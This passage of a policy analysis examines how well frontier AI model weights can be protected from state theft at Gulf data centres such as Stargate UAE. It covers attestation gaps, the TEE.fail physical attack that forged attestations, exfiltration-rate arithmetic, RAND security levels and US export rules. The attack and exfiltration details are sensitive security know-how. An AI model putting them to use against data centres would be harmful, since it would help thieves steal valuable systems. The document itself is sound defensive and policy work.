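With this arrangement, an administrator who works for the host can restart the server but can't use its operating system to read the weights. This improves on ordinary encryption, which is why RAND's experts supported the technology so strongly.

Attestation has some gaps even without physical access to the hardware. It proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, so a flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). It also doesn't cover the whole system. Large models run on many graphics processors at once, connected by a network that the server's host manages. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer using Nvidia's B300 servers could not yet verify the software and settings that direct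 traffic on that network.

The weights are also vulnerable in the graphics processor's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes them as protected there, but *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the protection is access control. The chip blocks unauthorised software from reading the memory but leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. Someone who could physically read the memory could therefore read the weights. Doing so is much harder than removing a drive, since the memory sits in the same package as the processor.

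### What physical attacks have achieved

The makers of these chips don't promise to stop an attacker who has physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* includes whoever physically hosts the hardware among the parties that a user of AMD's version has to trust. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they defend against, so users have to trust the place where the machine is. Thiergart and colleagues make the same criticism of commercial AI chips in general. They add that Blackwell graphics processors rely on the server's main processor for some of their protection, so a weakness in the main processor can undermine their security too.

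This is usually a reasonable compromise in an American cloud region. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that cloud providers have little reason to attack their own data centres because they have a reputation to protect. A government that wants the weights has different incentives, and the company that physically hosts the machines at Stargate UAE is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

Researchers have since shown that physical attacks can be cheap. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack on the memory of current Intel and AMD servers, described in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The team extracted the secret keys that sign attestation reports from Intel machines that Intel's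 own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then forge reports for machines with no protection. On the newest version of AMD's protection, they recovered signing keys from inside a sealed virtual machine.

The attack also affected Nvidia's system. Chuang and colleagues passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran work on a graphics processor without protection while the checks still passed. SecurityWeek quotes them as explaining that Nvidia's graphics processors depend on the Intel or AMD virtual machine as their anchor of trust. This is the most worrying result for a developer of frontier models, because if the developer's server in the United States accepts a forged attestation, it will send the key to a machine that the thief can read without having to open a graphics processor.

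The experiment has limits. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker also has to take over the server's operating system. OpenAI and Oracle operate the machines at Stargate UAE, so a technician working for the host would need to hack them as well as gain physical access, whereas Humain's staff could skip the hacking on machines that Humain administers. The researchers also tested Intel and AMD processors, while the GB300 systems planned for Stargate use Nvidia's Grace processor. The attack may not work there in the same form, but that is weaker assurance than a manufacturer's promise that physical attacks will fail.

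Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves the company's position unchanged, as it was after WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier physical attacks on servers with an older type of memory. Intel told the researchers that an update can't repair the memory encryption in its current processors. The weakness comes from a simpler form of encryption, which Intel adopted to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of the 512 megabytes its older design could protect. *TEE Anchor* (2026), published almost a year after the disclosure, still concludes that a fix requires hardware changes.

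Both companies reasonably argue that nobody can carry out these attacks without physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* therefore rates guarded data centres as more resistant. Since the disclosure, some users have started to check that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only particular processors in places they consider secure. These checks would expose a server that someone had moved to a private laboratory. They would help much less against the host state in Abu Dhabi, because the server would be in its expected location and the state could enter the building. An approved processor also stays on the approved list after somebody has extracted its signing key.

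An online forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, distinguishes three things: the chip's encryption and isolation, attestation, and a verifiable statement about who controls the hardware and whether anyone has tampered with it. Chip makers supply only the first two. For a site in the Gulf, somebody would have to supply the third, and a statement from the host state would offer little assurance because the host is the party it is meant to guard against.

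Supporters of the Gulf projects want US inspectors to fill part of this role. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, call for four layers of protection: cybersecurity, hardware controls, physical security and safeguards against planted or bribed staff. They accept that someone with physical access can easily fake a chip's reported location, so they recommend unannounced visits to count the servers. Counting would reveal missing chips, which have been Washington's main worry, but not a copied key or a server that somebody had altered and put back. Their staff safeguards include regular contact with both US and Emirati intelligence agencies, which is sensible against Chinese recruitment but offers no protection if the Emirati agency is the recruiter.

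### How quickly could the weights leave?

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them all out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so the theft might finish overnight before the company's staff noticed. At 1 megabit per second it would take about 185 days, which would give staff a good chance of noticing. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the weights per year is stricter still, at about 25 kilobits per second for this model.

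A busy commercial service would need far more than that. If a million people were each receiving 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, their answers alone would take up 1.6 gigabits per second. The company could set a lower limit for each group of machines, but a thief with access to many groups could take a different piece of the weights from each. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm the service.

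Network limits don't apply to a drive holding the weights that someone carries out of the building. Taking it to a laboratory an hour away moves the weights at an average of more than 4 gigabits per second. A host state could take the drive out through the front gate in a maintenance van, while a foreign thief would have to get it past the guards and out of the country.

Whether a thief can read the weights on a stolen drive depends on where the encryption key was stored. If the drive holds only the encrypted file and never held the key, the thief can't read the file, because no computer could guess a properly generated 256-bit key. If the key was stored on the same server, the encryption may protect nothing. Weights held only in a server's working memory normally disappear when it loses power, so a host state that wanted those would do better to leave the server running and study it in place.

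A thief who has the encrypted file can wait years for a chance to get the key. Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection for the key, because even at 25 kilobits per second, 256 bits can be sent in about a hundredth of a second. The company's best response to a missing drive is to encrypt its remaining copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, so that nobody can open the stolen file. It has to do this before the thief gets the old key, so it needs to learn of the theft quickly, but at Stargate UAE the people best placed to notice a missing drive may work for the building's owner.

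## What level do critics ask for?

Critics of the Gulf projects rarely specify a RAND security level (SL1 to SL5), and none of their main recommendations for the Gulf includes one. Think-tank researchers, members of Congress from both parties and independent commentators have asked for anything from "verifiable guardrails" to keeping the most advanced models out of the region. The demands specific enough to compare with RAND's benchmarks correspond to about SL2 or SL3, but protecting against the dangers critics describe, such as theft by foreign intelligence services, requires SL4 or higher.

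This mismatch exists partly because most critics were writing about chips. They feared that China would obtain Nvidia hardware through the Gulf or use it remotely, and some pointed to G42's past ties to Huawei. Counting servers and checking customers' identities help keep China from getting or using the chips, but neither stops someone from copying a model's weights.

### Levels for AI data centres in general

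People who use RAND's levels tend to write about AI data centres in general. Thiergart and colleagues drafted their SL5 standard for frontier AI development as a whole, and RAND's design for secure inference describes a purpose-built SL5 facility. A critic who cited either document to demand SL5 in Abu Dhabi would also have to show that the models there need it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* comes close to describing SL4 or SL5. It predicts that highly motivated and capable states, along with sophisticated insiders, will attack AI data centres, and that the threat will grow as models improve. By RAND's definitions, such states belong in OC4 or OC5. The description applies equally to data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi, so it isn't a special demand on the Gulf.

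### Demands that fit on the scale

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) made the most specific demand in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis published during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. They wrote that a good agreement could require large data centres that develop or deploy advanced models to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and to match the security that the federal government expects of contractors handling unclassified data. The host government would back these protections with legal guarantees, and Washington would be able to verify them.

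The Carnegie standard probably amounts to SL2, with some elements of SL3. Contractors that handle unclassified data don't need confidential computing or hardware caps on outgoing data, whereas SL4 requires both. The US government has stricter rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information, and RAND's SL5 benchmark starts from the strictest of these. A data centre could therefore meet the Carnegie standard and still be vulnerable to a capable intelligence service.

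In their Carnegie analysis, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted a limit on the number of chips in addition to this standard. They considered tens of thousands over two to three years a manageable risk, but warned that more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to build frontier-scale data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE would have about five times that many at its full gigawatt. If G42 owns the chips, it will have far more than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered manageable.

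*AI Oases* (Fort and Mulani, 2025), a study of both Gulf states' AI plans, recommended that the Commerce Department require data-centre operators to vet suppliers, arrange penetration tests and strictly control access. Developers would have to meet security benchmarks and encrypt stored weights, and customers who used very large amounts of computing power would have to prove their identity. Most of these measures belong at SL2 or SL3, though strict benchmarks could raise the level.

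In ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that export rules existed to keep chips physically secure and to prevent remote use from China. He allows that the Gulf agreements might do this better than the rules they replaced. To achieve this, he wants the United States to control and monitor the sites, physically and digitally, at least as tightly as it does at home. He thinks developers could probably reduce the risk of stolen weights, but he doubts they will do the work and thinks failure would be catastrophic.

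Mowshowitz's standard changes with American practice. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, so matching them then would have required roughly SL2 and some progress towards SL3.

### Guardrails without a standard

In May 2025 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported that a group of Democratic senators had written to the secretaries of commerce and state. The senators called the agreements "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" and wanted guardrails to stop sensitive technology from reaching China and Russia. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails". A guardrail could be anything from an access log to a sealed hardware device, so neither statement specifies a security level. RAND's levels also don't cover Moolenaar's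 request that guardrails be verifiable, because they describe how strong the protection is, not whether Washington can check it.

Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who had visited a data centre in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief that its controls were robust in many ways and that many such sites barred Chinese nationals. She was concerned that the United States could not easily get chips back after exporting them, so she said the controls had to be stringent and the Commerce Department had to be able to monitor them.

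Just Security's 2025 article *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* mostly raises open questions about what physical and cybersecurity conditions Washington would set, who would have remote access to the data centres, and how the United States could punish violations. It also says Gulf states could try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. The article sets no standard and says it is too early for a final judgement.

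Many of these questions were still open more than a year later. In *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It lists the theft of weights, the host's legal powers and long-term dependence among the risks, but does not think they necessarily rule out hosting abroad. Over the following nine months, it plans to develop a framework for comparing these risks.

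The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, focuses more on who runs the machines. Its *America's AI Exports Program*, first submitted to the Commerce Department in December 2025, recommends baseline security measures wherever a foreign country gets direct access to large amounts of computing power. These could include customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and measures against smuggling. Outside close allies, IFP prefers cloud services operated by US companies, because with direct sales the US gives up visibility and control once the chips cross the border. This argument is strongest where the US company also controls the building, which it does not at Stargate UAE.

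Chavez sets stricter conditions for countries whose legal systems can't credibly support oversight. US companies would need direct contractual control and would have to monitor the systems as they run, and the host would get only limited exposure to frontier capabilities. If these steps could not reduce the core risks to US technology and security, Washington would deny access until it found a solution. If theft by the host state is one of those core risks, these conditions imply at least SL4. But Chavez doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and he assumes that some leakage is possible in any deployment abroad.

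These proposals also include confidential computing, though mainly to protect customers' data rather than model weights. IFP recommends it to reassure foreign customers that an American provider can't read their data. Protecting American weights from a foreign building owner requires a different arrangement of keys. Customer privacy can also conflict with the monitoring Chavez wants, because a provider that can't see the data has more trouble recognising misuse.

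### Keeping the most capable models out

Other critics would keep some work out of the Gulf no matter how secure the data centres were. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan (2025) supports data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. She wants them to have strong cybersecurity and physical security, with the requirements of the Biden administration's cancelled AI diffusion rule as a baseline. But she would rely only on the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom for the most advanced training runs.

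*Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* goes further and argues that companies can find abundant energy in more reliable allied countries, such as Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security's 2025 article. Taken literally, that would rule out even inference in both Gulf states.

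The table compares the main demands. The levels in its last column are estimates based on RAND's definitions and do not come from the critics.

| Critic and date | Demand | Main reason | Estimated RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, May 2025 | NSA guidance and the contractor standard for unclassified data | Keeping control of frontier AI; diversion to China | SL2, with parts of SL3 |
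| Fort and Mulani, July 2025 | Supplier vetting, penetration tests, access controls, encrypted storage | Misuse or diversion by rivals | SL2 to SL3 |
| Mowshowitz in ChinaTalk, May 2025 | US control at least as tight as at home | Chinese access; distrust of the hosts | Same as US sites, then about SL2 to SL3 |
| Democratic senators, May 2025 | Guardrails on sales | Leaks to China and Russia | Too vague to estimate |
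| Moolenaar, May 2025 | Scrutiny and verifiable guardrails | Indirect Chinese access | Too vague to estimate |
| Adamson, May 2025 | Stringent controls that Washington can monitor | Exported chips are hard to recover | Too vague to estimate |
| Just Security, 2025 | Clear security conditions, US rights and penalties | Bargaining power may shift to the hosts | Too vague to estimate |
| IFP, December 2025, later revised | Baseline security; US-operated cloud outside close allies | Chip sales give up control | Too vague to estimate |
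| Brookings, August 2026 | Separate conditions for each workload and country | Theft, host legal powers, dependence | Depends on the workload |
| Chavez, October 2025 | US control and monitoring; no access if core risks remain | Weak oversight in the host country | At least SL4 if host theft is a core risk |
| Egan, July 2025 | Strong standards for Gulf sites; frontier training only in the US and its closest allies | New dual-use abilities; keeping the US lead | Unclear for inference; no level suffices for frontier training |
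| *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, 2025 | Build in more reliable allied countries | Reliability; moving a US industry abroad | No level suffices |

### The loss of oversight in July 2026

In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced chip exports to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that this may make model weights harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government now has less visibility, legal authority and freedom to act in the Gulf.

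The department had approved earlier sales to G42 and Humain on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". New shipments to the UAE don't carry those licence conditions, so officials may know less about how operators protect the machines and can't punish them for failing to meet the old requirements. A US company can still enforce its own contract, but it may be reluctant to take an important business partner to arbitration.

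Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within three to five years. The threat is weaker against a country that no longer needs licences. Washington could restore the requirement, and Just Security describes the decision to drop it as vulnerable to a change of leadership, but writing a new rule takes more time and political effort than refusing a licence.

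Just Security's claim is convincing about oversight but weaker about the security of any particular site. The rule did not change any site's safeguards, so a data centre that already met SL3 still met it immediately afterwards. Protection would decline only if operators relaxed measures that officials no longer checked. This is most likely on machines that G42 runs for itself. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI decides whether to send its weights and remains subject to US law.

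But Washington has fewer legal controls over weights than it once planned. The diffusion rule would have covered exports of weights as well as chips, according to Just Security's 2025 article, but the government abandoned it just before companies had to comply. Officials could then use chip licences to set security conditions at the sites that might receive weights. They have now given up that indirect control in the UAE, but not in Saudi Arabia, which the July rule left out.

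### The case for SL4

The critics' reasons and RAND's definitions together support an argument for SL4 with four premises:

1. The weights are valuable enough for a state to try to steal them.
2. At least one state with OC4 capability could attack the site.
3. SL3 would probably not stop it.
4. Contracts and the threat of retaliation would not make up the difference.

The value of the weights is the easiest to establish. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million. Even if only one operation in ten succeeded, a state would spend up to about $100 million per stolen model, still less than the cost of training one. This reasoning applies to recent closed models, such as the GPT-5.6 family that OpenAI runs in the UAE.

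The argument for SL4 holds even if neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia ever tries to steal a model, because most critics have China in mind, and RAND considers OC4 operations routine for the most capable states. The two Gulf states probably have OC4 capability too, but their motives are less clear. They can already buy access to American models, and a theft would put future deliveries at risk, but a stolen copy would free them from American limits on its use.

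The claim that SL3 would fail is more open to dispute, because some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were already enough. Their view is harder to defend in the Gulf, where the host state controls visas and buildings and so could more easily plant a job candidate or get past access controls.

Retaliation would deter a theft only if the thief expected to be caught, but SL4's physical cap on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the attempt.

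The threat of US retaliation still has some deterrent effect because the Gulf states have few other suppliers. Just Security's 2025 article cites reports that China would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, fewer than the 500,000 better Nvidia chips that the UAE alone hoped to import annually. The threat might therefore prevent an open seizure, but it is a poor substitute for SL4 in preventing secret copying of the weights.

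All four premises hold reasonably well for recent closed models, so the case for SL4 is strong. Extra software alone wouldn't meet it, because SL4 bars third parties from the protected machines. OpenAI would also need to change who runs the Stargate building, or show that G42's staff can't reach the machines in any useful way.

### The case for SL5

Critics who want SL5 have to show that SL4 would leave too much risk. They could argue that a leading state would make stealing the weights a top priority, that the host's control of the site makes the site unusually dangerous, or that losing the weights would be so serious that developers should take no chances.

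A top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion, more than the hundreds of millions spent training the weights, so the theft would make little financial sense for a thief that could train an equivalent model instead. But a state without enough advanced chips may be unable to train one at any price, and to that state a stolen model could be worth far more than it cost to train. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

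How much more depends on what the model can do and who can already use it. A foreign agency may be able to rent a commercial model through a shell company, which gives it less reason to steal the model. But the rented version keeps its safety training, and its developer can cut off access. An unreleased model with new military uses would be a much more plausible target for a billion-dollar operation. Even then, the attacker would have little reason to spend that much in Abu Dhabi if a copy in the United States were easier to steal.

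The argument from the host's position holds even if the host lacks a billion-dollar budget, because the host already has access that other attackers would have to buy. The argument is a good reason to ask for SL5 protection against attacks through buildings, suppliers and staff, but a weaker reason to ask for SL5 throughout. A reasonable demand might combine SL5 rules for guards, suppliers and staff with SL4 rules for software and networks, though the whole site would still count as SL4 under RAND's definitions.

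The argument from caution starts from the fact that a developer can't recall stolen weights. The Foundation for American Innovation also expects a theft to have national security implications. But permanence alone doesn't identify the right level, because the theft of a minor model would be just as permanent and do little harm. A developer might also pay for SL5 and still lose the weights.

RAND's 2026 SL5 design is for purpose-built facilities with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, but G42 has already finished Stargate UAE's first two buildings. Unless their builders planned for SL5 from the start, demanding it today would mean keeping the models out until someone built or rebuilt a suitable site.

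### The case for exclusion

The argument for keeping frontier work out of the Gulf rests partly on risks that the RAND security levels don't cover. Egan's main concern is that the most advanced training runs can produce unexpected abilities, including some with military uses. She wants those discoveries to happen where trusted allies can manage them. Her model is Pine Gap, a top-secret base in Australia that the United States and Australia have run together for decades. Stronger security at Gulf data centres would not give the United States the same relationship with the UAE.

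This reasoning is persuasive for training and for unreleased models. It is much weaker for inference with a model already on sale, because the developer has tested it and knows more about its abilities. Brookings sees particular risk at sites that develop frontier models, and it counts inference for research as part of that development, along with training. A ban on training alone could therefore miss some of the sensitive work.

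A host government can also use its power over a site without stealing anything, by ordering a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings warns that dependence on foreign data centres could give the host leverage in a diplomatic dispute. SL5 would not reduce that leverage, but spreading the work across several countries would, so fear of dependence is a clearer reason to limit the Gulf's share than to impose a complete ban.

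Keeping frontier AI out of the Gulf also requires somewhere else to build the data centres. *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* expresses confidence that allied countries have the energy, but Egan describes difficulties even in Britain and Australia, the two she trusts most. Britain has high energy costs and slow permitting, and Australia would need large batteries to back up its solar and wind power before it could supply a training site reliably. In the United States, data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection.

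The Gulf's advantage may be smaller than these delays suggest. Just Security's 2026 article estimates that before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with about two years in the United States. It projects that a six-month wartime delay and higher building and insurance costs would push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. If these estimates are right, keeping frontier training out of the Gulf would delay American companies only slightly, at least while the war risk lasts.

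The political downside is harder to estimate. The American Security Project, a US think tank, argues that broad export controls gave China more influence over AI in the Middle East, and Chavez thinks leaving the market to China is worse than managing some risk of leakage. Both objections are stronger against a complete ban than against Egan's proposal, which would allow data centres and American models in the Gulf but not the most advanced training. Her proposal would also let OpenAI's existing service in the UAE continue, so OpenAI would still have to decide whether to protect the model weights used there at SL4.

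## What do Washington, the companies and Gulf governments treat as enough?

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set security conditions for foreign data centres holding the weights of advanced American models. These conditions roughly match SL3 on RAND's scale. The Trump administration never enforced them, and the rules and licences it has issued for the Gulf set no public standard for protecting weights. US companies and the UAE have also offered assurances, but most of these concern chips.

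### The rule that covered weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wrote the Diffusion Rule mainly to limit exports of AI chips. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but it could rise as open models improved. The control excluded any model that took fewer operations to train than it would take to match the best openly published model, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text.

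Sending controlled weights abroad required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 close partners. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were not among those partners, so G42 and Humain had little prospect of receiving closed American weights legally. An American company could take its own weights to the Gulf without a licence only if the data centre met the rule's requirements for baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff.

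CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, gives the requirements in detail. The main ones for weights were:

- Store the weights on devices that no other organisation uses.
- Work out how much data each interface needs to release, and cap it at that rate.
- If an interface could leak the full weights within six months, allow access only through a narrow API (a fixed set of permitted requests).
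- Detect and defeat tampering, and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.
- Keep windows out of the server areas, and have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Vet everyone who has unescorted access, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
- Have an accredited outside assessor certify the site every year against FedRAMP High, the strictest US standard for cloud services that handle unclassified government data, plus several extra controls.

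Dedicated machines, narrow interfaces and an insider-threat programme are typical of SL3. The text did not require SL4's main additions: confidential computing, hardware-enforced data caps, and keeping third parties away from the protected machines. It was also much looser about outgoing data. Leaking a 2-terabyte model in six months takes a connection of about 1 megabit per second, 40 times the limit RAND suggests for SL4. RAND also advises companies to assume that a usable copy could be a tenth the size of the full weights. If so, an interface just slow enough to be exempt from the narrow-API requirement could leak a copy in about 18 days.

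BIS does not seem to have considered that the host state might steal the weights. Its vetting requirements excluded people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo, but a technician who had worked for Emirati intelligence could still have had unescorted access. The checks on a company's owners also focused on arms-embargoed countries. A general duty to analyse threats might have led an operator to consider the host, but the rule included no instructions for dealing with that threat.

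Stargate UAE might have qualified under the rule. For operators with advance approval from BIS, the rule accepted a facility if a company from one of the 19 places owned or operated it. OpenAI and Oracle operate the machines at Stargate UAE, although G42 owns and runs the building.

The rule was still stricter than some critics' later demands. It already required operators to follow the National Security Agency guidance that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended in May 2025, and FedRAMP High is stricter than the ordinary standard for contractors. The rule also restricted where companies could do the most sensitive work. Approved operators needed permission to train a controlled model outside the listed places, though they could run one there and do limited fine-tuning. They could put at most 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one unlisted country.

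The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would burden American companies and harm diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners, and it promised a replacement. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

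The old rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. After a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury advised that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it. OpenAI began running GPT-5.2 in the UAE during this period. If that model was above the threshold, its weights were formally subject to conditions that BIS had told its officials not to enforce.

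### Licences with unpublished conditions

Two days after the United States abandoned the rule, it and the UAE announced a framework for technology cooperation that included the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE has promised in return to prevent the diversion and misuse of sensitive US technology, and to match its own AI projects with investment in American data centres. Diversion usually means hardware ending up with somebody else, such as a Chinese company, so a promise to keep Emirati agencies out of the server halls would do more to protect the weights.

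On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department licensed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the deals, estimates that a gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips, so a full purchase would fill a data centre of about 70 megawatts. The department did not publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to the licences.

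The Middle East Institute wants the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators know what to invest in. Publication would also let outsiders compare the requirements with RAND's benchmarks. The US government already publishes the FedRAMP standards without publishing each provider's plan for meeting them, and it could do the same here. That would address the reasonable argument for secrecy, which is that a detailed security plan can help an attacker.

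Morgan Lewis, a law firm with an office in Abu Dhabi, provides some indirect evidence about the requirements. It reports that certain UAE companies have built compliance frameworks to meet enhanced US requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. The firm ties these requirements to earlier US approvals, so G42 is very probably one of the companies. If the requirements resemble those of the Diffusion Rule, a site that meets them would be at about SL2 or SL3. But they may protect weights less well than that. The licences were for chips that G42 and Humain would own, and the firm's description does not mention weights, so the requirements could be mostly about keeping track of hardware.

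### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable export-control group. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the recent US military operation Epic Fury, and its promises to prevent diversion.

The rule lifted the licence requirement only for certain recipients. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS still requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the recipient and every end user have its approval. Three groups have it:

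| Approved recipients | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, government contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

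BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm that holds a stake in Khazna. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS considers each applicant's record and ability to comply, along with US security and foreign policy interests.

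None of this sets a security level for weights. The rule's most relevant passage is a remark that the eight US companies may now import security equipment for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras, without a licence. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities to stop illicit buyers from diverting US goods. OpenAI and Oracle therefore decide how well to protect the weights at Stargate UAE, within whatever terms they have agreed with G42.

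The approval of Emirati government agencies also affects the security of the weights indirectly, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Until July, the UAE's armed forces and ministries needed Washington's permission to import the best chips, but they no longer do. A stolen model would now be more useful to the host state than before, though G42 could already have supplied the computing power from chips it had imported under licence.

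Anthropic is not on the list of US companies, but its models could still run in the UAE. The rule governs chips, and Microsoft and Amazon can both import as many as they like. The rule does not stop either company from running Claude on its own machines there, if Anthropic agrees.

G42's position is less certain, because G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 2027. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. Moving their legal headquarters to the United States might satisfy BIS, but it would not change who guards the data centres in Abu Dhabi.

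The deadline gives Washington back some of its leverage. BIS could renew the approval on condition that G42 keeps its own staff away from any machine that holds a US developer's weights and lets an outside assessor check this. That would be a direct way to protect weights in G42's buildings without a new rule for the whole country. BIS has no similar deadline coming up with OpenAI, Oracle or Microsoft.

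Core42 maintains that the July rule will strengthen AI security, and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). This view has some merit. Cameras and similar equipment are easier to import, and G42 has a strong reason to avoid any scandal before April. US companies can also bring in their own chips more easily, and a US company that owns its servers has better control over repairs and disposal than one that uses G42's. But all three effects depend on what the companies choose to do, whereas a licence condition would have obliged them to do it.

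### Saudi Arabia and the November 2026 rule

Saudi Arabia has no approved list. It is in country group D:4, for which BIS has enforced chip licences throughout, so Humain and any American company that builds in the kingdom still need permission for advanced chips. Washington can therefore attach security conditions to each shipment. This gives BIS more control over Saudi sites, where there is no public evidence of closed American weights, than over sites in the UAE, where OpenAI's models already run. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other countries in the region.

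A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to obtain a licence to supply any foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by using American chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in BIS's own unit of chip performance, and it works out at about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share their work count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

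This applies in the Gulf as elsewhere, and it addresses one of the critics' main fears. It does little to protect model weights, because a customer who rents some of a data centre's chips ordinarily can't reach a model on the others. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which summarises the rule, announces no change to the UAE's approved list. The rule formally restores the licence requirement for the D:4 countries, which confirms Saudi Arabia's position.

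The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. Nobody had enforced the category, so deleting it changed nothing at any data centre. But the Diffusion Rule's conditions on storing and training advanced models all referred to that category, so without it they have nothing to apply to. An administration that wanted to control the export of weights would first have to define them again.

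### What the companies and the hosts promise

Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42, which commits both companies to US security standards, is the most specific promise. The level is hard to judge without the agreement's text, because US standards range from the basic rules for federal contractors to those for Top Secret material. A commercial cloud agreement most likely requires something between SL2 and SL3. The quarterly reviews that Chavez describes could find an unvetted guard or a door that doesn't lock. Arbitration in London is less useful, because it could award Microsoft money for stolen weights but could not remove the thief's copies.

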